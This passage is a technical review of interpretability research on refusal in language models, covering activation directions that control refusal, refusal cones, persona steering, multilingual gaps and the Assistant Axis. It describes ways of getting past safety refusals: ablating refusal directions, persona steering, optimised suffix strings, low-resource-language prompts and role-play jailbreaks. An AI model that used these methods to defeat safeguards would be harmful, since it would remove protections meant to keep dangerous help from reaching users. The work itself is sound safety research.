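A model can also compute a refusal signal and still not refuse. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, studied this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They computed a "compliant persona" direction from two sets of system prompts. One set told the model to act as, for example, an unrestricted expert who answers every question in full. The other told it to refuse, deflect or bury its answers in warnings.

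Adding this direction at layer 20 reduced Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6%. In Qwen the rate fell from 69.0% to 31.9%. Safety classifiers flagged 42% of Llama's steered replies as harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, typically because they were incoherent or off topic. On 50 harmless questions, the same steering caused no loss of coherence.

The persona direction partly opposes the refusal direction but is mostly distinct from it, with a cosine similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The two could have been exact opposites, since one set of system prompts told the model to refuse. Zhong and Li conclude that direct cancellation cannot explain the effect. That is a little too strong, because they added the persona vector at three times a reference length, and at that strength even a modest overlap could cancel part of the refusal signal.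 The persona direction was also nearly perpendicular to the Assistant Axis, which runs from the average of many role-played characters to a model's default character.

To find where the suppression occurs, the researchers kept the persona steering at layer 20 and tried several ways to restore refusal.

| Intervention | Refusal rate, Llama | Refusal rate, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
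| Persona steering at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Steering, refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Steering, refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Steering, persona direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
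| Steering, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li interpret these results as evidence for a gate in the late layers, where the persona determines whether the model expresses a refusal it has already computed. The results in two of the rows follow almost entirely from the experiment's design. Removing the persona direction at layer 18 has little effect because the steering vector is only added at layer 20. Removing it at layer 20, immediately after the vector is added, largely undoes the steering.

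At layer 22, two layers after the steering, removing the persona direction restored most of Llama's refusals and all of Qwen's, so the suppression still depended on that component of the activation. At layer 24, removal restored only about half of Llama's refusals and few of Qwen's, probably because other parts of the network had already responded to the persona signal and passed on its effects along other directions.

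In the control experiment, deleting a random direction at layer 22 does not restore refusal. This control is weak, as in other ablation experiments, because deleting a random direction hardly changes the activations.

Adding the refusal direction early, at layer 14, did not restore refusal, which Zhong and Li take as further evidence that the persona acts later. But although Llama Guard flagged 98% of Llama's replies as unsafe, GPT-4o found almost no usable harmful information in them, giving them an average rating of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 3. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction at this layer may have disrupted the model in some other way.

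The experiment gives good evidence that a persona direction can block refusal late in the network. It is less certain that this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers imposed the persona with a strong steering vector. A next test could check whether unsteered activations along the persona direction predict which harmful requests a model accepts. The model's representation of its *user* may matter too. *User Persona Subspaces Modulate Refusal Behavior in Language Models* describes low-dimensional subspaces that encode features such as the user's knowledge and intent and influence refusal.

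### Refusal before post-training

Base models, which are trained only to predict text, already refuse some harmful requests, although researchers commonly assumed that models learn to refuse only during post-training. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) tested three base models, Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion), on 100 harmful requests in a chat-like format. The base models refused 48% of these requests on average, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both kinds of model refused only about 3% of harmless requests.

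In Qwen and Gemma, the refusal direction from the chat model also controlled refusal in the base model. Adding it raised the refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88%, and ablating it removed nearly all refusals. Kissane and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthened a mechanism these two models already had.

Developers trained both models after the release of ChatGPT, so the training text may have contained ChatGPT's refusals. LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT. The model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and steering it often produced claims that it did not understand or could not help. Ablating the direction found in LLaMA 1 did not stop refusals in that model or in Vicuna, a chat model built on it, but ablating the direction found in Vicuna's own activations did stop Vicuna's refusals. This is consistent with ChatGPT's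 text having supplied the mechanism in the newer models, but LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference equally well.

The refusal rates of base models depend heavily on the prompt. Pythia, a 12-billion-parameter base model trained on a public dataset, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt contained only labels for the user and the assistant. Adding a sentence about a helpful and polite assistant raised the rate to 100%, though many of these refusals were again claims of incompetence. A base model continues the kind of document its prompt resembles, and refusals are plausible in a conversation with a polite assistant.

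*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) followed refusal through successive versions of OLMo, an open model. The base version rarely refused, and ablating its estimated refusal direction had a negligible effect. A working direction was present after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example responses. Ablation became more effective after later stages of training, but the directions from all the post-trained versions were closely aligned with the final one.

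*Base LLMs refuse too* mainly tested whether the chat model's refusal direction works in the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse and found that the base model's direction transfers poorly to the trained model, including in Gemma 2 9B. The two findings are compatible, because a base model may already respond to the direction that the chat model uses but refuse so inconsistently that the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless prompts mostly reflects things other than refusal.

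Random variation in the choice of prompts is probably too small to explain a large mismatch between refusal directions. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) re-estimated refusal directions from resampled data, and the estimates had cosine similarities above 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The similarities fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 only in the early and middle layers of post-trained versions of Qwen3 8B. Most plausibly, some base models already contain a usable refusal direction, and post-training makes them refuse far more often and changes the direction somewhat.

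### Refusal across languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated English prompts into 13 other languages and found that ablating a refusal direction computed from the English prompts made models comply with many more harmful requests in every language. This suggests that the direction does not just encode English phrases such as "I cannot". Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, ablating any of them raised compliance to around 90% or more in nearly all languages.

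The researchers also found that the directions for different languages were roughly parallel, but the models did not refuse equally often in every language. Without any intervention, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to how clearly a model separates harmful from harmless requests. They measured this with the silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is highest for compact, well-separated clusters. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 for German. Separation cannot be the whole explanation, because German scored lower than Yoruba (0.32), yet the model complied with only 3.5% of the harmful requests in German.

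Yoruba was the only language in the study with very few resources for training models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The model already complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, so in the last two ablation had little room to raise the rate. Ivanova therefore measured the share of the remaining room that it closed:

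effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

Ablating the English direction raised compliance in Bashkir from 87.9% to 97.7%, an increase of only 10 points but 81% of the possible increase. Ablating the direction computed from Bashkir prompts lowered compliance to 72.2%, an effect of −1.30 when measured as a fraction of the possible increase. The Belarusian direction worked well in most of the languages tested.

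Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal in any language. The evidence for this is stronger for Bashkir than for Tajik. Ablating the Tajik direction raised compliance from 4.9% to 33.2% in English and from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian. These effects are substantial, though much smaller than those of the English direction.

A likely reason for the poor performance is that the model seldom refuses in these languages, which leaves few refusals from which to estimate a direction. The choice of layer may also have contributed. Ivanova compared the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one, but their similarity was highest around layers 35 to 40. For Tajik, similarity to the English direction peaked around layers 20 to 25. The prompts were also machine translations, and Ivanova could check the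 Bashkir ones least reliably.

Adding the English refusal direction still reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik, so the model can refuse in languages where it rarely does so unprompted. In some languages, the failure seems to occur between representing a request as harmful and refusing it. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found languages in which a linear probe could still detect harmful requests from a model's activations, but the activations were not far enough along the English refusal direction to trigger a refusal.

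## How many directions refusal needs

Arditi and colleagues needed only one direction to control refusal of harmful requests. Later researchers have reported five and eleven directions, and have found a kind of refusal that even five directions do not reliably control. Some of these numbers are counts of the directions that can control refusal, while others are counts of the directions that an experimenter must add or remove together, so they conflict less than they seem to.

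### Refusal cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. They started with a random vector r and used gradient descent to reduce the sum of three losses:

- an ablation loss, which is low if the model answers harmful requests when r is absent;
- an addition loss, which is low if the model refuses harmless requests after the addition of r;
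- a retention loss, which is low if ablating r barely changes the model's output on harmless requests, as measured by KL divergence.

These correspond to the three conditions for mediation. In seven chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, the optimised directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means direction. They also had milder side effects; for example, the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average.

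The researchers then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A refusal cone of N dimensions contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λᵢ below zero and at least one above it,

where the basis vectors b₁ to b_N are perpendicular and have length one, and every r in the cone should control refusal. A two-dimensional cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂. The weights cannot be negative because −b₁ would push the model away from refusal, so a cone covers only part of the subspace that its basis vectors span.

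To test the cones, the team sampled 256 directions from each and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, and conclude that no single direction governs refusal. However, the weakest sampled directions became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, most of all in the smaller Qwen models. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the decline was large at five dimensions. The dimension of a cone therefore depends on how weak an effect one still counts as control.

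Directions from the same cone seem to affect somewhat different prompts. In the small Gemma model, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone on each prompt and kept the best result. When the number of attempts was small, this worked better than randomly sampling the same number of outputs with one direction.

### Perpendicular directions that still interact

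Two perpendicular directions may belong to the same mechanism. Removing a direction v from an activation does not change its projection onto a perpendicular direction r at that layer, but later layers can read v and write to r.

Removing one direction from a model's activations can change the projection on another, even when the two are perpendicular. Suppose that v = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), and that a later layer adds the projection on v to the projection on r. That layer turns an activation of (3, 1) into (3, 4). If an experimenter removes v first, the activation is (0, 1) and the layer adds nothing, so the projection on r ends up at 1 instead of 4.

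Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of interaction in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They optimised a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference in means, and found that ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, called representational independence. Directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer,

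- ablating μ does not change cos(x, λ), and
- ablating λ does not change cos(x, μ).

The team added a penalty for violating this criterion to the three losses and searched for one direction at a time. Each had to be independent of the difference in means and of every direction already found. Several such directions suppressed refusal more than random vectors did, although those found later had weaker effects. In the small Gemma model, removing more of these directions together had a larger effect, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference in means. Removing several differences in means from different layers brought no such improvement.

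Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. The evidence is suggestive, but the criterion only covers how strongly each direction appears in the activations, so two directions can be independent by this criterion and still feed into the same decision. They also used the difference-in-means direction to generate the answers and refusals that served as training targets. All the optimised directions were therefore trained to reproduce the effects of that one direction, and they acknowledge that using the same targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms could be.

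Because these directions come from optimisation, the model may not normally use them. To check whether text can affect one of the independent directions, the team optimised strings to weaken it when appended to harmful requests. They succeeded, and some of the strings got past the model's refusal training. Text can therefore affect the direction, but this does not show that the model uses it when refusing an ordinary request. The team also optimised the strings to make the model comply, so the change along the direction may not have caused the compliance.

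### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues studied 11 kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Six are based on safety or content policy, such as refusing to write hate speech, help with crimes or give advice that requires a professional. Four are responses to requests that are incomplete, have no determinable answer, require abilities the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. The eleventh comes from XSTest, a benchmark for detecting excessive refusal.

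For each kind of prompt that a model should decline, the researchers computed a difference in means from 32 such prompts and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma, the directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, but some pairs were far outside that range. The similarity was 0.92 for hate speech and crime, and −0.06 for incomplete requests and XSTest. Sampling error cannot explain such differences, because directions from separate samples of the same kind had average similarities of about 0.97 or more. The safety, policy and XSTest directions formed one group, and the remaining four formed another.

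Joad and colleagues then steered the models on 200 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. At the strength used for their main results, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones. The results for Llama and Qwen were similar, except that the direction for incomplete requests raised refusal to only 65% of harmful and 70% of harmless prompts in Llama, and had almost no effect in Qwen. The researchers compare the directions to a single control knob because steering with any of them increases both justified refusals and over-refusals.

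Ablating one of the 11 directions, however, usually prevented only a small share of refusals across the whole range of prompts, and in Gemma most of the directions had almost no effect. Ablating a separate direction derived from safety data removed most refusals of harmful requests, but the models still declined 11% to 49% of the requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as people.

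Joad and colleagues also report that a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds of refusal suppressed refusal broadly in all three models, which they take as evidence of a large shared component. The results in the appendix support this less strongly. The main figures for the mixed direction match those for other, more selective sets of prompts, while the actual mixtures were on average only about half as effective and varied widely between samples. One of the most effective sets came entirely from a single dataset, so the choice of examples may matter more than mixing different kinds of refusal.

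### Why addition cannot count dimensions

Many different directions can induce refusal even if the model uses only one. Suppose that a model's decision to refuse depends on the projection of its activation onto a direction u. Adding αr changes that projection by α times the cosine similarity of r and u:

u·(x + αr) = u·x + α cos(u, r)

If r has a cosine of 0.5 with the refusal direction u, adding r moves the activation half as far along u as adding u would. Doubling the strength α makes up the difference. Any direction with a positive cosine to u will therefore induce refusal at a high enough strength, unless it ruins the output first. So finding 50 directions that work under addition does not show that refusal has more than one dimension.

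The 11 directions in the study by Joad and colleagues overlap enough for this to matter. Their published similarities imply that each direction has a cosine of between 0.48 and 0.95 with the average of the other ten. The table compares each direction's similarity to the crime direction with its effect on Gemma at 60% of the strength used in the main experiment. The crime direction is only a convenient reference, and if there is a shared refusal direction, it may differ from the crime direction.

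| Direction for | Cosine with crime direction | Harmless prompts refused at moderate strength |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete requests | 0.40 | 47% |
| Treating the model as a person | 0.41 | 66% |
| Requests beyond its abilities | 0.48 | 69% |
| Indeterminate requests | 0.57 | 71% |
| XSTest | 0.72 | 96% |
| General safety, WildGuardMix dataset | 0.73 | 99% |
| Unqualified advice | 0.80 | 100% |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.81 | 99% |
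| General safety, CoCoNot dataset | 0.89 | 96% |
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 100% |
| Crime | 1.00 | 100% |

The four directions with cosines below 0.6 cause clearly less over-refusal than the others. At full strength the difference almost disappears, because a model that already refuses nearly everything cannot refuse much more. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the results in their main experiment are nearly identical because they applied the directions at high strength, and that the effects differ at moderate strength.

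Ablation is a stricter test because it has no strength setting to turn up. Suppose that an activation has a projection s onto u and that none of its other components lie along r. After the removal of r, the projection onto u is

s(1 − cos²(u, r))

If the cosine between two directions u and r is 0.5, removing r from an activation along u leaves three quarters of its projection on u. For example, take u = (1, 0), r = (0.5, 0.87) and an activation of (10, 0). Adding 8r raises the projection on u from 10 to 14, as adding 4u would, but removing r lowers it only to 7.5. A direction can therefore be good at inducing refusal but poor at suppressing it, as most of the 11 directions were.

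The refusal cones show the same asymmetry. When Wollschläger and colleagues added directions sampled from the cones to the Qwen models' activations, nearly all the directions induced refusal, even in high-dimensional cones where many were poor at suppressing it. A researcher who tested only by addition would have concluded that the cones had more dimensions.

Ablating directions one at a time can also exaggerate the number of dimensions. If five perpendicular directions each have a cosine of about 0.45 with u, ablating any one of them removes a fifth of the projection on u. If losing a fifth were enough to stop a refusal, a model that used only u would have a five-dimensional refusal cone. The basis vectors would have the smallest effect, which would shrink as the number of dimensions increased. This fits the weakening that Wollschläger and colleagues observed, and they note that the basis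 vectors, which form the boundaries of the cone, tend to fail first.

A single direction, u, could also explain why removing several directions has a cumulative effect. Four perpendicular directions, each with a cosine of 0.5 to u, would each remove a quarter of the projection onto u and together remove all of it. This simple model leaves out the effects of later layers. The explanation also requires the difference in means to be a fairly poor estimate of u, since the representationally independent directions barely affect the difference in means. Nobody has shown whether this explanation or several separate mechanisms is correct.

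### Shared features and different styles

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to study what the 11 directions have in common. For each kind of refusal, they compared how often each latent was active on prompts the model correctly refused and on harmless prompts it answered. They then averaged the directions of the ten latents with the largest differences. Adding this average increased both refusal and over-refusal in Gemma and Llama, while vectors made from random latents had much weaker effects.

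To measure the overlap between 11 kinds of refusal, the researchers listed the 1,000 highest-scoring of 16,384 latents for each kind, at three layers of Gemma. Between 878 and 893 latents appeared in all 11 lists, depending on the layer. The researchers describe these as a shared core, with a tail of latents that appear in only a few lists and correspond to particular topics or styles of refusal.

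The size of the core may be misleading, because a list of 1,000 latents probably includes many whose activity differs very little between the two sets of prompts, and ten of the 11 lists used harmless prompts from the same source. The latents' meanings are also uncertain. A language model labelled one latent as detecting requests for harmful public messages when given examples from all the datasets, but as detecting unsupported media formats when given examples from one category.

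A shared core feature would explain how different directions can have similar effects. Suppose A is the core feature, B and C determine the style of refusal, and all three vectors are perpendicular to each other and equally long. Then A + B and A + C have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding either one to the activations increases A and makes refusal more likely, while B or C affects the wording.

The style of refusal did change clearly in Gemma. A language model classified 25 replies for each steering direction by the reason they gave. With the direction for requests beyond the model's abilities, every refusal mentioned the model's limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% treated the request as unclear. With the general safety direction from WildGuardMix, all appealed to safety or ethics. The reasons matched the directions less closely in the other models. In Llama and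 Qwen, the direction for treating the model as a person mostly led to safety refusals instead of reminders that the model is an AI.

Different topics could have caused some of these differences in style. To check, the researchers rewrote the prompts behind several directions, keeping each topic but changing the reason for refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the new direction raised the number of refusals that cited such limits from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three of the five other rewrites shifted the style slightly towards the target. The reason for a refusal therefore affects the direction somewhat, even when the topic stays the same.

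### Steering dimensionality

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026) defines steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions, t, that reliably induce refusal when added and suppress it when removed. Control over refusal should improve as the number of directions used, k, rises to t, then level off. The researchers counted a response as a success only if it was coherent and showed the intended behaviour.

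*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* compares two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. One is the refusal of harmful requests that models learn in safety training. The other is "general" refusal, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because the prompt says to refuse everything. For each kind, the researchers collected 200 contrasting pairs and computed the difference between the activations in each pair. They then extracted one, two, three or five directions from these differences using three methods:

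- k-means clustering, which groups similar differences and uses the average of each group;
- PCA;
- singular value decomposition (SVD), which resembles PCA but does not subtract the average first.

With k = 1, k-means gives the ordinary difference in means.

One direction was enough for safety refusal. Adding it to activations on harmless requests induced refusal nearly as well as adding several directions, and removing it suppressed refusal of harmful requests. It also worked when the prompt told the model to decline harmful requests. PCA, k-means and SVD all found effective directions in Qwen, but PCA failed to do so in Llama. This is unsurprising, because PCA discards the average difference.

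General refusal was harder to control. In Llama, three directions from k-means did nearly as well as five in the addition test, but ablating up to five did not suppress refusal in any of the four test settings. In Qwen, ablation changed the model's refusals but often made its answers incoherent. The researchers conclude that even a five-dimensional subspace cannot reliably capture this kind of refusal.

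Removing the safety-refusal directions also had little effect when the prompt told the model to refuse everything. Safety refusal and instructed refusal therefore appear to depend on at least partly different activity. However, the ablation method may partly explain this result. The researchers removed directions only in the middle third of the layers, so later layers could have added the refusal signal back.

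### How the contrasting pairs affect the count

The two sets of pairs also differ in what the texts contained and when the activations were measured. For safety refusal, the researchers compared harmful prompts with harmless ones and measured activations before the model began to answer. For general refusal, both texts in a pair contained the same harmless question, followed by either a refusal or a helpful answer. The researchers measured activations at the end of the completed text, so these directions may represent *having written* a refusal, which is not necessarily what leads a model to refuse.

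One result from *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* makes this explanation especially plausible. In Llama, the directions from completed responses failed to suppress refusal even on ordinary harmful requests, where one direction from the prompt comparison was enough. They failed there because they were the wrong directions, not because refusal needs more than five. They may also be the wrong directions for suppressing refusal in response to an instruction.

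A fairer comparison would use the same harmless questions with and without an instruction to refuse, and measure the activations for both just before the reply. If one direction from those pairs could induce and suppress instructed refusal, both kinds of refusal would be one-dimensional but use different directions. Until researchers run such a test, we don't know how many directions instructed refusal needs.

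Comparing harmful with harmless prompts does not separate refusal from harmfulness. *ALTSTEER* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing harmful requests that a model refused with ones it answered. The refused requests may still be more obviously harmful than the answered ones.

The direction depends substantially on which prompts are compared. Joad and colleagues compared refused harmful prompts with answered harmful ones and, separately, with answered harmless ones. In Gemma, the two resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, depending on the data. Another direction, found by comparing refused and answered harmless prompts, had a similarity of only about 0.1 with the usual harmful-versus-harmless direction in their largest dataset. If both comparisons had isolated refusal, the similarity should have been much higher.

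A common reference set can also make directions look more alike. Ten of the 11 directions in the main comparison subtract the average activation on harmless prompts from the same pool. If the average activations for all the kinds of refusal and for the harmless prompts were equally far apart, the directions from the harmless average to the others would still have cosine similarities of 0.5, because two sides of an equilateral triangle meet at 60 degrees. The typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore not strong evidence of a common refusal mechanism by themselves, and the steering results are better evidence.

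Differences in wording and topic can instead make related refusals look more distinct. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 213 closely matched sets of four prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One prompt in each set asks for something the model cannot know, such as the phone number of a fictional person. Another makes a similar request that the model should refuse for safety or privacy reasons. The other two are harmless counterparts to these requests, one for each, that the model can answer.

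The directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most alike, across three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and versions the researchers had trained further. In the data from Joad and colleagues, where the prompts were not matched, 23 of the 24 similarities between a safety or policy direction and one of the four directions for other reasons for refusing were below 0.70. This suggests that matching the prompts removes some of the apparent differences, although the studies also differ in models, layers and the exact kinds of refusal.

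Safety refusals and knowledge refusals are highly similar but not interchangeable. Son and colleagues trained probes to distinguish prompts that call for refusal from harmless ones. Probes trained on safety refusals classified the knowledge prompts with 80% to 86% accuracy, but probes trained on knowledge refusals classified the safety prompts with only 58% to 63% accuracy. The two kinds of refusal seem to share a large component, but the knowledge probes also rely on information that does not help recognise safety refusals.

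### What the different numbers mean

The studies count different things, so their numbers can all be right.

| What the researchers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions that can each control refusal (Wollschläger and colleagues) | Up to five, with weaker effects in larger cones |
| Directions for different kinds of refusal (Joad and colleagues) | Eleven distinct but overlapping directions |
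| Directions needed to control safety refusal (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*) | One in each of two models |
| Directions needed to control instructed refusal (*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*) | Unknown, since five from completed responses were not enough |

If every direction in a five-dimensional cone suppresses refusal by itself, an experimenter can remove any one of them, and the cone's steering dimensionality is one. Five overlapping directions do not establish five separate mechanisms. Similarly, distinct directions for different kinds of refusal can share a component that makes refusal more likely and have other components that affect the reason the model gives.

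Safety refusal may need more than one direction in some models. In *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, Winninger (2026) found that removing one direction had limited effect in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, a newer family of reasoning models, and that removing several had a larger effect. In the 8-billion-parameter version, however, only the first direction reliably induced refusal.

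## Persona and the Assistant Axis

A single direction seems less likely to control a character than a refusal, because a refusal is one decision and a character combines many traits. A chat model answers as a helpful AI assistant unless the prompt asks for another character, such as a pirate or a tax lawyer. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), some early writers saw a language model as a simulator that could play any number of passing characters, while more recent ones give the assistant a special place because post-training makes it the default. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that roughly measures how far a model has moved away from this default.

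### Mapping characters

The researchers studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, including *editor*, *jester*, *ghost* and *hive*. For each role, they collected 1,200 responses by combining five system prompts with 240 questions whose answers should depend on the speaker, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. They collected another 1,200 from each model in its default character, using the same questions with a neutral system prompt or none.

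Lu and colleagues discarded the responses in which a model had not taken on its role. For each role, they averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play, so one role could produce two vectors. They then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

Four principal components explained 70% of the variation between roles in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. These numbers are small for a space with thousands of dimensions, but well above one. The first component was very similar in all three models, with bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' loadings on it, which measure how closely each role vector lines up with the component, correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. Later components were less similar. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran from collective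 beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers, but in Gemma it ran from informal to systematic roles.

The default assistant lay 3% of the full range from one end of the first component, but much nearer the middle on the next nine. This is good evidence that the first component is related to the assistant, because the researchers ran the PCA on the role vectors alone.

The persona components explained between 19% and 34% of the variance in activations across 18,777 responses to ordinary chat messages. The rest presumably reflects the content and grammar of the text.

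### Defining and testing the axis

The Assistant Axis is a difference in means:

a = (average activation in the default character) − (average of the fully role-played role vectors)

At the middle layer, the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first principal component in all three models. At a cosine of 0.71, only about half of the axis's squared length lies along the component, so the two are not interchangeable. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of the Llama model in the main study, the first component did not clearly separate assistant-like roles from others. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend computing the axis directly as a difference in means.

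To test whether the axis affects behaviour, the researchers chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger. Models usually play these roles while describing themselves as AI. The researchers steered the models away from the assistant and asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "Where did you come from?" Steering made all three models more likely to drop their AI identity. When the prompt told Qwen to be an economist, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Gemma more often invented nonhuman identities.

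Stronger steering away from the default made Llama and Gemma write in a mystical, theatrical style. This may be partly because such steering moves the model towards the average role and beyond it, and the list of roles includes oracles, ghosts and other fantastical characters.

Steering towards the assistant made models harder to manipulate through role-play. The researchers used 1,100 jailbreak prompts, each pairing a harmful request with a persona who would comply with it. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the requests alone. Steering greatly reduced the rate, usually without making the model refuse. When Llama was given the role of a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, the steered model suggested a boycott.

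### The axis before post-training

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the axis exists in base models. When they repeated the analysis with the base version of Gemma, each role's vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the corresponding vector from the chat model. However, the base model was processing responses that the chat model had written, which weakens the evidence. The result shows that both networks represent the differences between those texts in nearly the same way, but not that the base model would produce the same characters.

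A steering experiment gives better evidence. The researchers took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the activations of the base versions, and had the base models complete openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The completions described more therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer people with a religious purpose. They mentioned agreeable traits, such as being friendly or kind, more often. Post-training therefore seems to build the assistant largely from helpful human characters the model already learned, and then to add further associations, such as being an AI.

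### Persona drift

Models can leave their default character without anyone asking them to. Lu and colleagues had three frontier models play human users in conversations of up to 15 turns with the models being tested. They ran 100 conversations for each combination of topic, simulated user and tested model. In coding and most writing conversations, the tested models stayed close to the assistant end of the axis. They moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

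The model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, so the word "drift" can mislead by suggesting a gradual slide. The researchers used an embedding of each user message, a list of numbers that summarises its meaning, to predict where the next response would fall on the axis. The embeddings explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only 10% of the variance in how far the model had moved since its previous response. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model near the assistant end of the axis, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its inner experience moved it away. Because users also respond to the model, each may still push the other further over a long conversation.

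A model can also move back toward the assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's usual range. In half of the repeated runs, it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport, although it had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests.

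Coding conversations may be less stable than these results suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) examined long sessions of models working as coding agents and found drift in models from several organisations, though the amount varied widely across the 23 models tested. It measured drift by having a judge score the models' text, whereas Lu and colleagues measured activations in much shorter conversations. Condensing a session's history did not reliably reverse the drift.

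### Distance from the assistant and harmful answers

Lu and colleagues tested whether a model is more likely to give harmful answers after leaving its default character. They built 2,750 opening turns from 275 roles and ten harmless questions, then followed each with 440 harmful requests in separate conversations. The model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated moderately with the rate of harmful answers in the second (r = 0.39 to 0.52), so position explains about 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate.

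A model's position on the axis indicates whether it has left its usual character, but not which character has replaced it. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end, but farther away their frequency depended on the character. *Angel* and *demon* lie at similar distances from the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers.

Telling the angel and the demon apart would require a second direction. Suppose the first coordinate measures closeness to the assistant and the second measures benevolence, with the angel at (−5, 3) and the demon at (−5, −3). A monitor on the first coordinate reads −5 for both. If an experimenter raises any first coordinate below −1 to −1, the characters move to (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). Both are now closer to the assistant, but they still differ in benevolence by the same amount.

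Even so, capping works fairly well. With the best settings, it reduced harmful answers to the role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four benchmarks of general ability. If 65% to 89% of the jailbreaks work without capping, a 60% reduction leaves about 26% to 35% still working. The reported reduction may also be slightly too high, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of jailbreaks and benchmarks that they report. Capping along the first principal component instead of the Assistant Axis was less effective.

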